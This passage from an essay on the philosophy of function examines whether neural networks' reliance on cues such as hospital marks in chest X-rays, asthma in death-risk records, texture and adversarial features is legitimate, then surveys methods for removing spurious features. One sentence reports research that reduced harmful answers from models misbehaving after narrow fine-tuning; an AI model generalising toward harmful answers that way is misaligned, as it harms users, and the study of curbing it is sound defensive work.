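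This suggestion was a reply to Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, who defend the selected-effect account in *Selection is Inescapable*. In one objection, they describe an epidemic of pneumonia that stops most people's lungs from supplying enough oxygen. If functions are regular contributions, lungs seem to lose theirs just when doctors most need to say that something is wrong with them. Dong and Piccinini answer that a part's function is what it does when it does contribute. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, for example, but those that help an animal reproduce do so by fertilising one.

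Without the requirement of regularity, this answer would wrongly give the network's response to the token a function at the new hospital. The token still points the right way for half the patients there, and whenever the response helps, it does so by shifting the estimate in the direction the token indicates.

Fabian Hundertmark raised a further problem in a comment on the Dong and Piccinini post. If no part of the type has to produce the effect, a womb would have the function of releasing eggs, since it would be useful if wombs did that. The token response would likewise have the function of detecting lesions, which would make it defective, but by a standard that no response of its kind has ever met. If some parts must produce the effect, Hundertmark thinks the problem of the epidemic comes back.

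### Self-maintenance

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed the organizational account in 2009. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the account, a part has the function of doing F when doing F helps maintain the system's complex organization, which in turn keeps the part in existence. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because the blood feeds the whole body, including the heart's own muscle. The heart malfunctions when it no longer supports the body properly. Organisms need this mutual support because they fall apart without a constant supply of energy and materials.

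A trained network does not maintain itself. Its weights stay the same in a file whether it diagnoses everyone correctly, gets every diagnosis wrong or never runs. The response to the token and the rest of the network do nothing to preserve each other. A network in training is slightly more like a self-maintaining system, because developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a response fades unless it keeps lowering the loss. But even then, the training program and the people who pay for the electricity maintain the network, and the response does not maintain them.

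Treating the whole series of updated networks as one system that maintains itself would face an objection that Artiga and Manolo Martínez raised to the organizational account in biology. Parents pass on things, such as eggs and sperm, whose functions benefit the next generation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Artiga and Martínez argue that an account broad enough to include these has to span several generations, and so becomes a historical account. Similarly, if a response has a function because its effect on earlier versions of a network explains its presence in later ones, its function depends on the history of training, which favours the token.

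The system could also include people. Good diagnoses may persuade the training hospital to renew its contract, which gives the company money to run the network, so the token response survives because it helped with the diagnoses. This is a real loop of mutual support. But a hospital might also renew the contract because the network is cheap, or because its doctors like confident answers and nobody checks them. At the new hospital, the token response makes the network much more confident without making it more accurate. It could help keep the network in use there for years, and would then have an organizational function even though half the patients got the wrong diagnosis.

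## Four disputed cases in image and risk prediction

The two-cue network had known weights, known training data and a stated use, but most real disputes lack at least one of these. Researchers in these disputes mostly accept one another's measurements but disagree about whether the network relies on the right things. Four such disputes are documented well enough to apply the accounts of function to them.

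### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

The metal token comes from a 2018 study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays and kept the Indiana X-rays for an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

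| Trained on X-rays from | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, both mixed | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.733 on NIH's alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone. The combined score was higher because the test mixed two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without examining the lungs, would score 0.861. The network's drop to 0.815 in Indiana reflects the loss of the advantage it gained from telling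 the two hospitals apart, although it looks like a shortcut failing in a new environment. The network still did better in Indiana than the other two networks, but the margin of error is wide because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

Zech and colleagues also varied the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the two hospitals had the same rate, the trained network scored 0.739 on the mixture and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the mixture and 0.641 in Indiana. This experiment is close to the retraining test for a selected effect, and it suggests that the networks came to rely on hospital marks because those marks predicted the label.

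The evidence about the token itself is weaker than most retellings imply. Bell and Wang, for example, say the pneumonia network learned to detect it. But the heat maps that highlighted the token came from a second network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. That network was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues say only that a network *can* use such marks to predict disease indirectly. The network also didn't need the token to identify the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 out of 49 image regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty, perhaps because of differences in image processing or compression.

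To show that a mark has a causal role in diagnosis, researchers would have to change it and see whether the diagnosis changes. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits real chest X-rays for such tests. The paper also points out that a network trained to recognise many diseases at once may learn less obvious shortcuts, using signs of one disease as a substitute for signs of another.

If training counts as selection, the response to hospital marks has the function of shifting the estimate towards each hospital's own rate of pneumonia. The shift should be large, since the odds of a pneumonia label were about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Indiana is outside the Normal conditions for this response, but nothing in the network is broken. On the causal-role account, the response's contribution also depends on the task. Within one hospital, a mark that appears on every X-ray can't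 help to rank the patients, though it can help to get the percentages right. In a queue that mixes patients from different hospitals, it could account for most of the network's ability to rank them.

The deployment account comes closer to settling the case. For screening patients in Indiana, the response is illegitimate. But if a company reads X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai in a single queue and wants doctors to see the most likely cases first, the response seems to serve the intended use, as long as the difference in recorded pneumonia rates reflects a difference in illness. Some of the difference may come from labelling instead, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a report as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. To that extent, the response predicts how a hospital's reports are labelled, which doesn't help diagnose patients.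 To apply the account, the company would need to know how much of the difference reflects illness, which Zech and colleagues' figures don't show.

Restricting the network to one hospital would not remove the problem either. Another of their networks distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%).

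More recent work has focused on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. Unlike a token, a drain means much the same at every hospital, so the network's dependency on drains may generalize well. Zech and colleagues had already warned that such a network might miss patients in an emergency department, who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet. The dependency is illegitimate for that use, however stable it is, but it would be reasonable for counting how many inpatients have had a collapsed lung.

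*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) gives an explanation that fits both drains and hospital marks. When a feature correlates strongly with a disease, the disease is much more common among patients who have the feature, and the network's estimates reflect that difference. The paper proposes calibrating each group's estimates as if the disease were equally common in all groups, and reports that this did much better than the existing methods it tested. On this view, detecting the drain is harmless, and the mistake is in the base rate the network associates with it. But equal rates are also an assumption about where the network will be used. On a ward where patients with drains really do have more collapsed lungs, the correction would make the estimated probabilities less accurate.

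### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Treatment can also hide a danger instead of revealing it. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s project that used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a conventional statistical model. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

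The rule was true of the records. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous in combination with pneumonia that they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked well enough that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients. Some invented figures make the problem clear:

| Patients | Risk of death with ordinary care | Risk with intensive care | Care they received | Risk in the records |
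|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 10% | 4% | Ordinary | 10% |
| With asthma | 20% | 5% | Intensive | 5% |

A model trained on these records forecasts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma, and 50 out of every 1,000 do die. But the forecast is accurate only as long as nobody uses it to decide who gets treatment. If the hospital uses the model to send home everyone whose forecast risk is below 6%, 200 out of every 1,000 patients with asthma will die, even if care at home is as good as ordinary hospital care.

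Retraining on newer records would not necessarily help. If the hospital sent these patients home for a year, the records would show a risk of 20%, so the next model would recommend intensive care for them. After a year of that care, the records would show 5% again.

The asthma rule is not spurious under any of the main statistical definitions. Asthma lowers the risk of death in these hospitals because of how doctors respond to it, so the association is causal. The association would also be stable across hospitals that treat asthma the same way. A random test set from the same records would only confirm that using asthma improves the predictions.

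The selected-effect account also gives the rule a function, since the rule survived by making the forecasts more accurate. But the account helps by directing attention to why the rule worked in the past. It worked because doctors gave these patients intensive care without consulting the model. Using the model to allocate care would remove that condition. A developer who asked why the rule had worked could have foreseen the danger before any patient went home.

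The intended use then determines whether the dependency is legitimate. A hospital manager who wants to forecast next month's deaths under current practice should keep the asthma rule, but the rule is dangerous for deciding whom to admit. Deciding admissions was the project's purpose from the start, so no one has to invent an intention after the fact, as critics of the token might have to. On a causal-role account, the asthma term in the model contributes to forecasting and interferes with triage, and both claims can be checked against the same table.

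It is less clear that asthma is to blame. The records showed which patients died under the treatment they received, but the project needed to know who would die without it. Any condition that doctors treat aggressively could therefore mislead the model in the same way. The project's researchers could have corrected their neural network for asthma, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned, so they decided against using it on patients. Caruana and colleagues' solution was a model with separate curves for different patient characteristics, which doctors can inspect and edit. Doctors still have to recognise which curves reflect the disease and which reflect the treatment.

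### Texture and shape in photographs

In the third case, no lives are at stake, and it is harder to say what would count as a mistake. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Many of these classifiers are convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan a picture with small filters and combine the results over many layers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether such networks recognise objects by their shape, as people were known to do. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then assigned each picture to one of 16 categories.

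When people chose either the shape's category or the texture's, they chose the shape's 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the three other networks did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. Many researchers took this as evidence that networks recognise objects by a shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the retrained network's answer matched the shape 81% of the time. The original network therefore relied on texture because texture predicted the labels well, not because of the network's design. Networks restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among their top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

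Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test. The "texture" in the mixed pictures included colour and pieces of outline, and it filled the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and reduced texture by smoothing away fine detail while keeping the edges.

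| Share of original accuracy kept | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The finer shuffle reduces performance by far the most, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts.

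Two papers from 2026 have reopened the question. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that a large drop in accuracy may mean only that the shuffle destroyed more information than the smoothing did. They measure the damage by how well a fixed set of simple image statistics can still separate the categories. If *J* is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage is 1 − *J*(altered)/*J*(original). At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorted shapes, which again suggests that texture matters more. They also replaced the shuffle with a smooth distortion, so the reversal may partly result from that change as well as from the new damage measure.

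Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find that many of the original mixed pictures are hard for anyone to recognise. When networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape correctly in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues add that shape bias, a ratio between the two, does not show how well a network uses either. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%.

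The causal-role account explains how such results can conflict without any of them being wrong. Suppose both cues match the label in every X-ray, and a network has a weight of 1.6 for the token and 1.4 for the lesion. In images where the cues conflict, the network follows the token every time, so a test like Geirhos and colleagues' would show a complete bias towards the token. Switching off either cue leaves every answer correct, so a test like Burgert and colleagues' would find no difference between them. The first test measures which cue the network follows when the two conflict, and the second measures how much accuracy it loses without each one.

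On the deployment account, whether relying on texture is legitimate depends on the field. Texture is useful for labelling ordinary photographs. ResNet-50 correctly labelled 76.1% of ImageNet photographs after normal training, but only 60.2% after training on the repainted ones alone. Training on both and then fine-tuning on the originals gave 76.7%, so developers do not always have to choose between texture and shape. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite pictures relied much more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did, while medical networks tended to depend on colour. The satellite networks' reliance on texture makes sense because a wheat field, for example, has no characteristic outline. A cat with an elephant's skin has no correct label under any of these uses, and Geirhos and colleagues told their participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

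The intended use of a network sometimes makes human vision the standard. People supplied the labels, and a photo search is supposed to find what its users would call a cat. Scientists who use networks as models of human vision also need them to process images as people do. Jiang and colleagues, for example, tested how well features from different networks predict activity in the human visual cortex.

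If the aim is only to classify objects correctly, human likeness is at best indirect evidence. Geirhos and colleagues found that their shape-based network handled almost every kind of distortion they tested better, except blurring, which it handled worse. That is a reason to prefer shape if users will submit noisy pictures, whether or not people also rely on shape. However, Burgert and colleagues cite later work in which neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicted how well a network generalizes.

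The comparison can also make people look better than they are. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds and machines against an inflated idea of human performance. If silhouette icons helped produce the score of 95.9%, part of the gap between people and networks came from the answer screen. Burgert and colleagues, who used written category names, still found a large gap between people and the basic ResNet-50, but almost none between people and CLIP. Even a fair comparison would show only that the network differs from us, not what goes wrong because of the difference.

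### Patterns that people cannot see

People can see texture, but they don't notice the change in an adversarial example, a picture altered slightly in a way that makes a network give a different answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often exploit patterns that really predict the label. Many researchers had regarded the failures as bugs, caused by too little data or by quirks of high-dimensional mathematics.

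In their definitions, a feature *f* maps a picture *x* to a number and is scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and E is the average over pictures.

- A feature is **useful** if E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ* for some *ρ* > 0.
- It is **robustly useful** if E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ* for some *γ* > 0, where the minimum is over every change *δ* that an attacker may make.

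A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels that vary independently. In pictures of cats, each pixel is brighter than average by 2% of its standard deviation, and in pictures of dogs it is darker by the same amount. Nobody could see this difference in any one pixel, but the sum of all the pixels averages two of its own standard deviations from the midpoint, so it identifies the animal 97.7% of the time. An attacker who darkens every pixel of a cat picture by 4% of a standard deviation reverses the signal, so the sum is right only 2.3% of the time.

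To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly until a trained network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the picture with that class. A picture that looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". In one version they chose the wrong class at random, and in the other they gave all pictures from the same original class the same wrong label. They then trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

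| Training pictures | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet (broad categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most striking. If every dog in training carries the label "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will mislabel ordinary dogs as cats. To do well on the test, it has to ignore what people see and rely on the faint pattern that made the first network answer "cat". That pattern must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats, or it would not help.

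The online journal Distill published several replies. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the result is a special case of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it was right about 63% of the time, and had it label all 50,000 training pictures. He then discarded every picture that it had labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 unaltered pictures, all wrongly labelled, classified 49.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. In another experiment, a network trained on pictures of clothes that a digit classifier had labelled recognised handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. So wrong labels can convey much of what the network that produced them has learned, even without adversarial changes to the pictures.

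*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that this restates the team's original hypothesis. Their experiments worked when the second network had a different design from the first, so it can't simply have recovered the first one's weights. The second network must have learned features from the first, and these could have helped on ordinary pictures only if they predicted the labels there. Wallace's mislabelled pictures may work the same way. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass as a frog, and the second network will learn that association, which is often right.

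The reply seems correct about what the experiment shows. Wallace explains how the information reached the second network, but the dispute was about whether that information was useful. Some adversarial examples are bugs, however. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that fool one network but not others and that teach a new network nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to deny it.

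Distillation matters more for the selected-effect account. The first network relied on the faint patterns because they lowered its loss on correctly labelled photographs, so its responses to them have the same kind of function as its response to a cat's ears. A converse experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this. They rebuilt the training pictures so that, as far as possible, only features used by an attack-resistant network still predicted the labels. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that was much harder to fool. The second network in the mislabelling experiment is in the same position as a student network trained on a teacher's answers. Training selected its responses for matching the wrong labels, so its success on ordinary photographs is a lucky side effect.

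On the deployment account, both networks' responses are legitimate for sorting untampered photographs, but they are a liability wherever someone might tamper with the input, as with the stickers that make a driving system classify a stop sign as a yield sign. For most practical purposes, this account settles the question. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a "human phenomenon" because people chose the standard of similarity by which the two pictures count as the same. For a road sign, though, that standard is justified because the sign's makers meant people to read it.

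### Signal, noise or processing artefact

If a network predicts how proteins fold by using patterns that nobody can perceive, scientists will want to know whether those patterns belong to proteins, even if the predictions are correct. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this question to Goodman's puzzle about which properties we may project into the future. He argues that researchers have overlooked the possibility that a pattern may be a processing artefact, rather than a real property of the things in the picture or random noise. Processing artefacts, such as lens flare in a photograph, arise systematically when an instrument interacts with the world.

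The Doppler effect shows how an artefact can both mislead and inform. A train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it moves away. If the horn sounds at 440 hertz and the train travels at 30 metres per second, a person beside the track hears about 482 hertz and then about 405. A listener unaware of the effect would conclude that the horn had changed its note, but anyone who knows the cause can use the shift to calculate the train's speed. Weather radar measures the movement of rain in the same way.

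The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what might happen inside a network. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1, the sum overshoots to about 1.18 just after the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the signal jumps but exaggerates how high it goes. In a recording of a heartbeat, it could help a doctor time the beats but cause a serious error in setting a pacemaker's voltage.

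We can test whether the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are artefacts in this sense by checking whether very different methods detect them. The researchers trained networks of five designs on the systematically mislabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also the ones most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. This counts against the patterns being a quirk of one design. But the designs have a lot in common, and an artefact of what they share would appear in all of them. The patterns may also be real but beyond human perception. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, so they can see real differences in plumage that we can't.

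It is unclear whether "artefact" describes a pattern's origin or its function. If the word means an undesirable pattern, whether something is an artefact depends on the purpose, so the Gibbs overshoot is an artefact for the pacemaker but not for timing the heartbeat. A definition by origin seems better, because it lets us call the Doppler shift an artefact and still say that forecasters are right to use it. Under that definition, calling a pattern an artefact does not settle whether a network may rely on it.

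But origin alone doesn't separate artefacts from signals. The shadow on a chest X-ray also arises when an instrument interacts with the world, because a machine has to send rays through the chest to produce it. We call lens flare an artefact, and not the shadow, because we use a photograph to show the scene in front of the camera, and the flare isn't part of that scene. An engineer who photographs a lamp to test a lens wants to see the flare. The label "artefact" therefore combines a fact about how a pattern arose with an assumption about the instrument's deployment function, or what it is for.

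Tracing a pattern's origin would still be worthwhile. Suppose researchers found that one of the faint patterns in cat photographs came from the way a popular brand of phone compresses images of fur. A biologist studying cats would have no use for the pattern, but a developer would know that it might vanish with the next model of phone, and could decide whether the extra accuracy justifies frequent retraining.

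## Removing features judged to be spurious

A developer who finds that a network relies on a metal token or on a phone's image compression can try to remove that dependency. People can disagree for years about whether a dependency is spurious, but removing it requires a decision about whether to keep each part of the network. Researchers have developed several methods for making this decision, using a person's judgment, a language model or a formula.

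### A classifier of professors and nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT and tested it on short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a small Pythia language model with one extra layer on top, and they trained only that layer.

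SHIFT then works as follows:

1. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the language model's internal activity *x* as a sum, *x* = Σ *fᵢ*(*x*)*vᵢ* + *b* + *ε*(*x*). Each *vᵢ* is a fixed direction, *fᵢ*(*x*) is how active that direction is (usually zero), *b* is a constant and *ε*(*x*) is what the autoencoder fails to capture. Each direction is a "unit" that people can often interpret.
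2. A program estimates how much switching off each unit would change the classifier's confidence in the right label. In this case 67 units mattered enough to keep on the list.
3. A researcher reads the passages that activate each unit most, along with the words that it makes more or less likely, and judges whether the unit is relevant to the person's profession.
4. The researcher switches off the irrelevant units, of which there were 55. A unit that responds to "RN" and "nurse" stayed, while one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women went.
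5. If necessary, the researcher retrains the top layer on the same biographies to recover lost accuracy.

| Classifier, on the balanced test set | Right about profession | Answer matches gender | Right about profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SHIFT | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 units switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
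| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The average improvement is large, but removing the gender units raised accuracy only on male nurses and female professors, from 24.5% to 84.5%. Accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.3% to 92.5%. We can calculate these figures from the first two columns because the answer for a male nurse or a female professor matches gender exactly when it is wrong about the profession. Anyone who only had to classify people like those in the training data would have been better off keeping the gender units.

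### The researcher's judgement

Marks and colleagues openly base their standard on intention rather than on how well a signal predicts the label. They write that "the problem with unintended signals is that they are *unintended*".

Suppose a second team has the same biographies and labels but wants a gender classifier, perhaps to study how newspapers write about women. The first two steps would produce the same 67 units with the same estimated effects. In the third step, the second team would keep the unit for female-related words and switch off the one for nursing. The training history fits both classifiers equally well, so the choice between them depends on the researcher's idea of the task.

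Once the task is to identify professions, a researcher can be right or wrong about whether a unit helps with it, so the judgement isn't arbitrary. Marks and colleagues compared the units they chose with the 55 units most responsible for predicting gender, which they found using the gender labels of the balanced set. Removing either set gave 88.5% accuracy on profession, but removing the researchers' choices gave better accuracy for the worst group, at 76.0% against 62.9%. The researchers also had to be able to interpret the units. When Marks and colleagues tried to judge individual neurons instead, they could interpret almost none and gave up.

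Removing features judged to be spurious works better with better autoencoders. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for one subject area. Without retraining, accuracy in predicting profession rose to 90.2%, and accuracy for the worst group reached 88.5%.

In 2025 Helena Casademunt and colleagues used a method called concept ablation fine-tuning to remove unwanted concepts during training. While a language model learns from new examples, the method deletes activity along an unwanted direction *v* by replacing the activity *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, where *v* has length one. The model then can't use the concept represented by that direction to fit the examples. They applied the method to models that give harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It reduced such answers about tenfold without making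 the models worse at the task they were learning. Because the training data stayed the same, the choice of directions had to determine how the models generalized where the data left that open.

### Replacing the researcher

Reading dozens of units is slow, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, gave the job to a language model. They wanted a quick test of autoencoders, and scored each one by how much of the possible improvement it delivers:

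score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86.

The language model rated how closely each unit was related to gender and to profession. Even after the researchers adjusted the instructions, its agreement with a person's ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It tended to miss units that were related to a concept. The researchers also offer a version without the language model, which switches off the units that contribute most to predicting gender. That version is faster, but whoever sets up the test has already decided that gender is the spurious signal. The researchers acknowledge that their tests rest on "subjective hypotheses" about what autoencoders should learn.

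The test soon became part of a larger benchmark, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Most designs got worse at separating gender from profession as they grew from about 4,000 units to 65,000. A likely reason is that a large autoencoder splits one concept among many units, so switching off a few leaves the rest working. The exception was Matryoshka, a design that learns broad and narrow concepts together, though its advantage did not appear in a smaller language model. Methods without autoencoders did better on several of the benchmark's tasks. *Aligned Training* (2026) reported a new way of training autoencoders that consistently improved removal scores on a Pythia model.

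These scores measure how cleanly a tool can remove gender, but they can't show that gender should be removed, because the benchmark's designers decided that when they chose which labels to test on.

*UNMASK* automates more of the decision. A language model is given training examples without their labels and lists recurring patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task. The method keeps the patterns that predict a label, then uses a language model to edit each one out of some examples while preserving their meaning, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. In a dataset of sentence pairs, for example, the word "never" predicts contradiction. Of ten such patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar classifier, relied on six. In reviews, the method found patterns that predicted the verdict, but the classifier used none of them, and training it not to use them did not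 help. So even if everyone agrees that a feature is irrelevant, the classifier may not depend on it.

Two other methods from 2026 don't require anyone to name the unwanted feature. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) rescales a network's internal activity so that it varies equally in every direction, then trains a final layer on it. This removes the advantage that simple features usually have. The results were weaker for sentence pairs than for pictures: the final layer came to rely on more complex features, but accuracy for the worst group stayed about the same. The paper's explanation is that simple features need not be the spurious ones.

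*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks an image classifier's activity into concepts and ranks them by a score that requires only class labels. Suppressing the top concepts improved accuracy for the worst group by up to 17.9 percentage points on pictures of landbirds and waterbirds, and by up to 10.4 on photographs of celebrities. In the celebrity photographs, the suppressed concepts correlated only weakly with gender, which researchers usually treat as the spurious attribute. The paper concludes that the method finds spurious information beyond the usual categories. That may be true, but a gain for the worst group doesn't show that the concepts were irrelevant to the task. The people who defined the groups also chose whose accuracy would count.

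### How removal can do harm

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that removing a feature can reduce accuracy even when the remaining features contain all the information, and their simplest examples use only a few numbers.

Suppose the true answer is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃, where the three *z*'s are legitimate features. A spurious feature *s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃ adds no information, because the *z*'s determine it. The only training example has *z* = (1, 0, 0), so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training tends to produce the one with the smallest sum of squares. That set puts a weight of 2 on *z*₁ if *s* is unavailable, but a weight of 1 on each of *z*₁ and *s* if *s* is available, because 1² + 1² is less than 2².

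| New case | True answer | Prediction with *s* | Prediction without *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* = (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| *z* = (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The training example contained no information about *z*₂ or *z*₃. Using the spurious feature *s* amounts to an assumption about both, which happens to be right for *z*₂ and wrong for *z*₃. Removing *s* therefore hurts people who differ in *z*₂ and helps those who differ in *z*₃. Balancing the data so that *s* no longer predicts *y* doesn't guarantee that removal will help, since the result also depends on how the legitimate features vary in training and in use.

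They found the same pattern in photographs of celebrities. They trained a network on 1,000 labelled examples to detect whether each person wore lipstick, and also gave it a separate input recording whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
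| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The overall loss of one point combines large gains and losses. A developer should remove the input if they care about the worst group and keep it if they care about the average. The results in the table aren't enough to decide which of these priorities is right.

In a filter for toxic comments, removing words such as "gay" made accuracy more equal across the groups that the comments mentioned. For comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments and fell by 40 on toxic ones. But some of the labels were biased. For example, people had labeled a comment toxic when it merely said that a user was gay, so part of the drop in accuracy came from the filter no longer reproducing their prejudice.

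Khani and Liang also show that removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. When they removed hair colour from the lipstick network's inputs, accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3% because the network relied more on earrings. More training data reduced the accuracy lost through removal, as did a method in which the full network labels extra photographs and a new network is trained on those labels without the earrings input. This method brought overall accuracy back to 83.2% and kept accuracy for the earrings-only group at 58.7%.

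*What is Missing?* (2026) describes a failure that is harder to notice. In a set of photographs of skin, coloured patches appeared only beside benign spots, and a network learned to use them. The usual remedy penalises the network during training if the patch area contributes to the answer "benign". This reduced the bias, but the network still misclassified malignant spots when the researchers added a patch. It had learned to treat the *absence* of a patch as a sign of cancer, so a patch counted as evidence against "malignant". With only two possible answers, this works much like evidence for "benign". The penalty did not remove this dependency because the developers had defined the unwanted response only as "patch means benign".

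### Keeping an unstable feature

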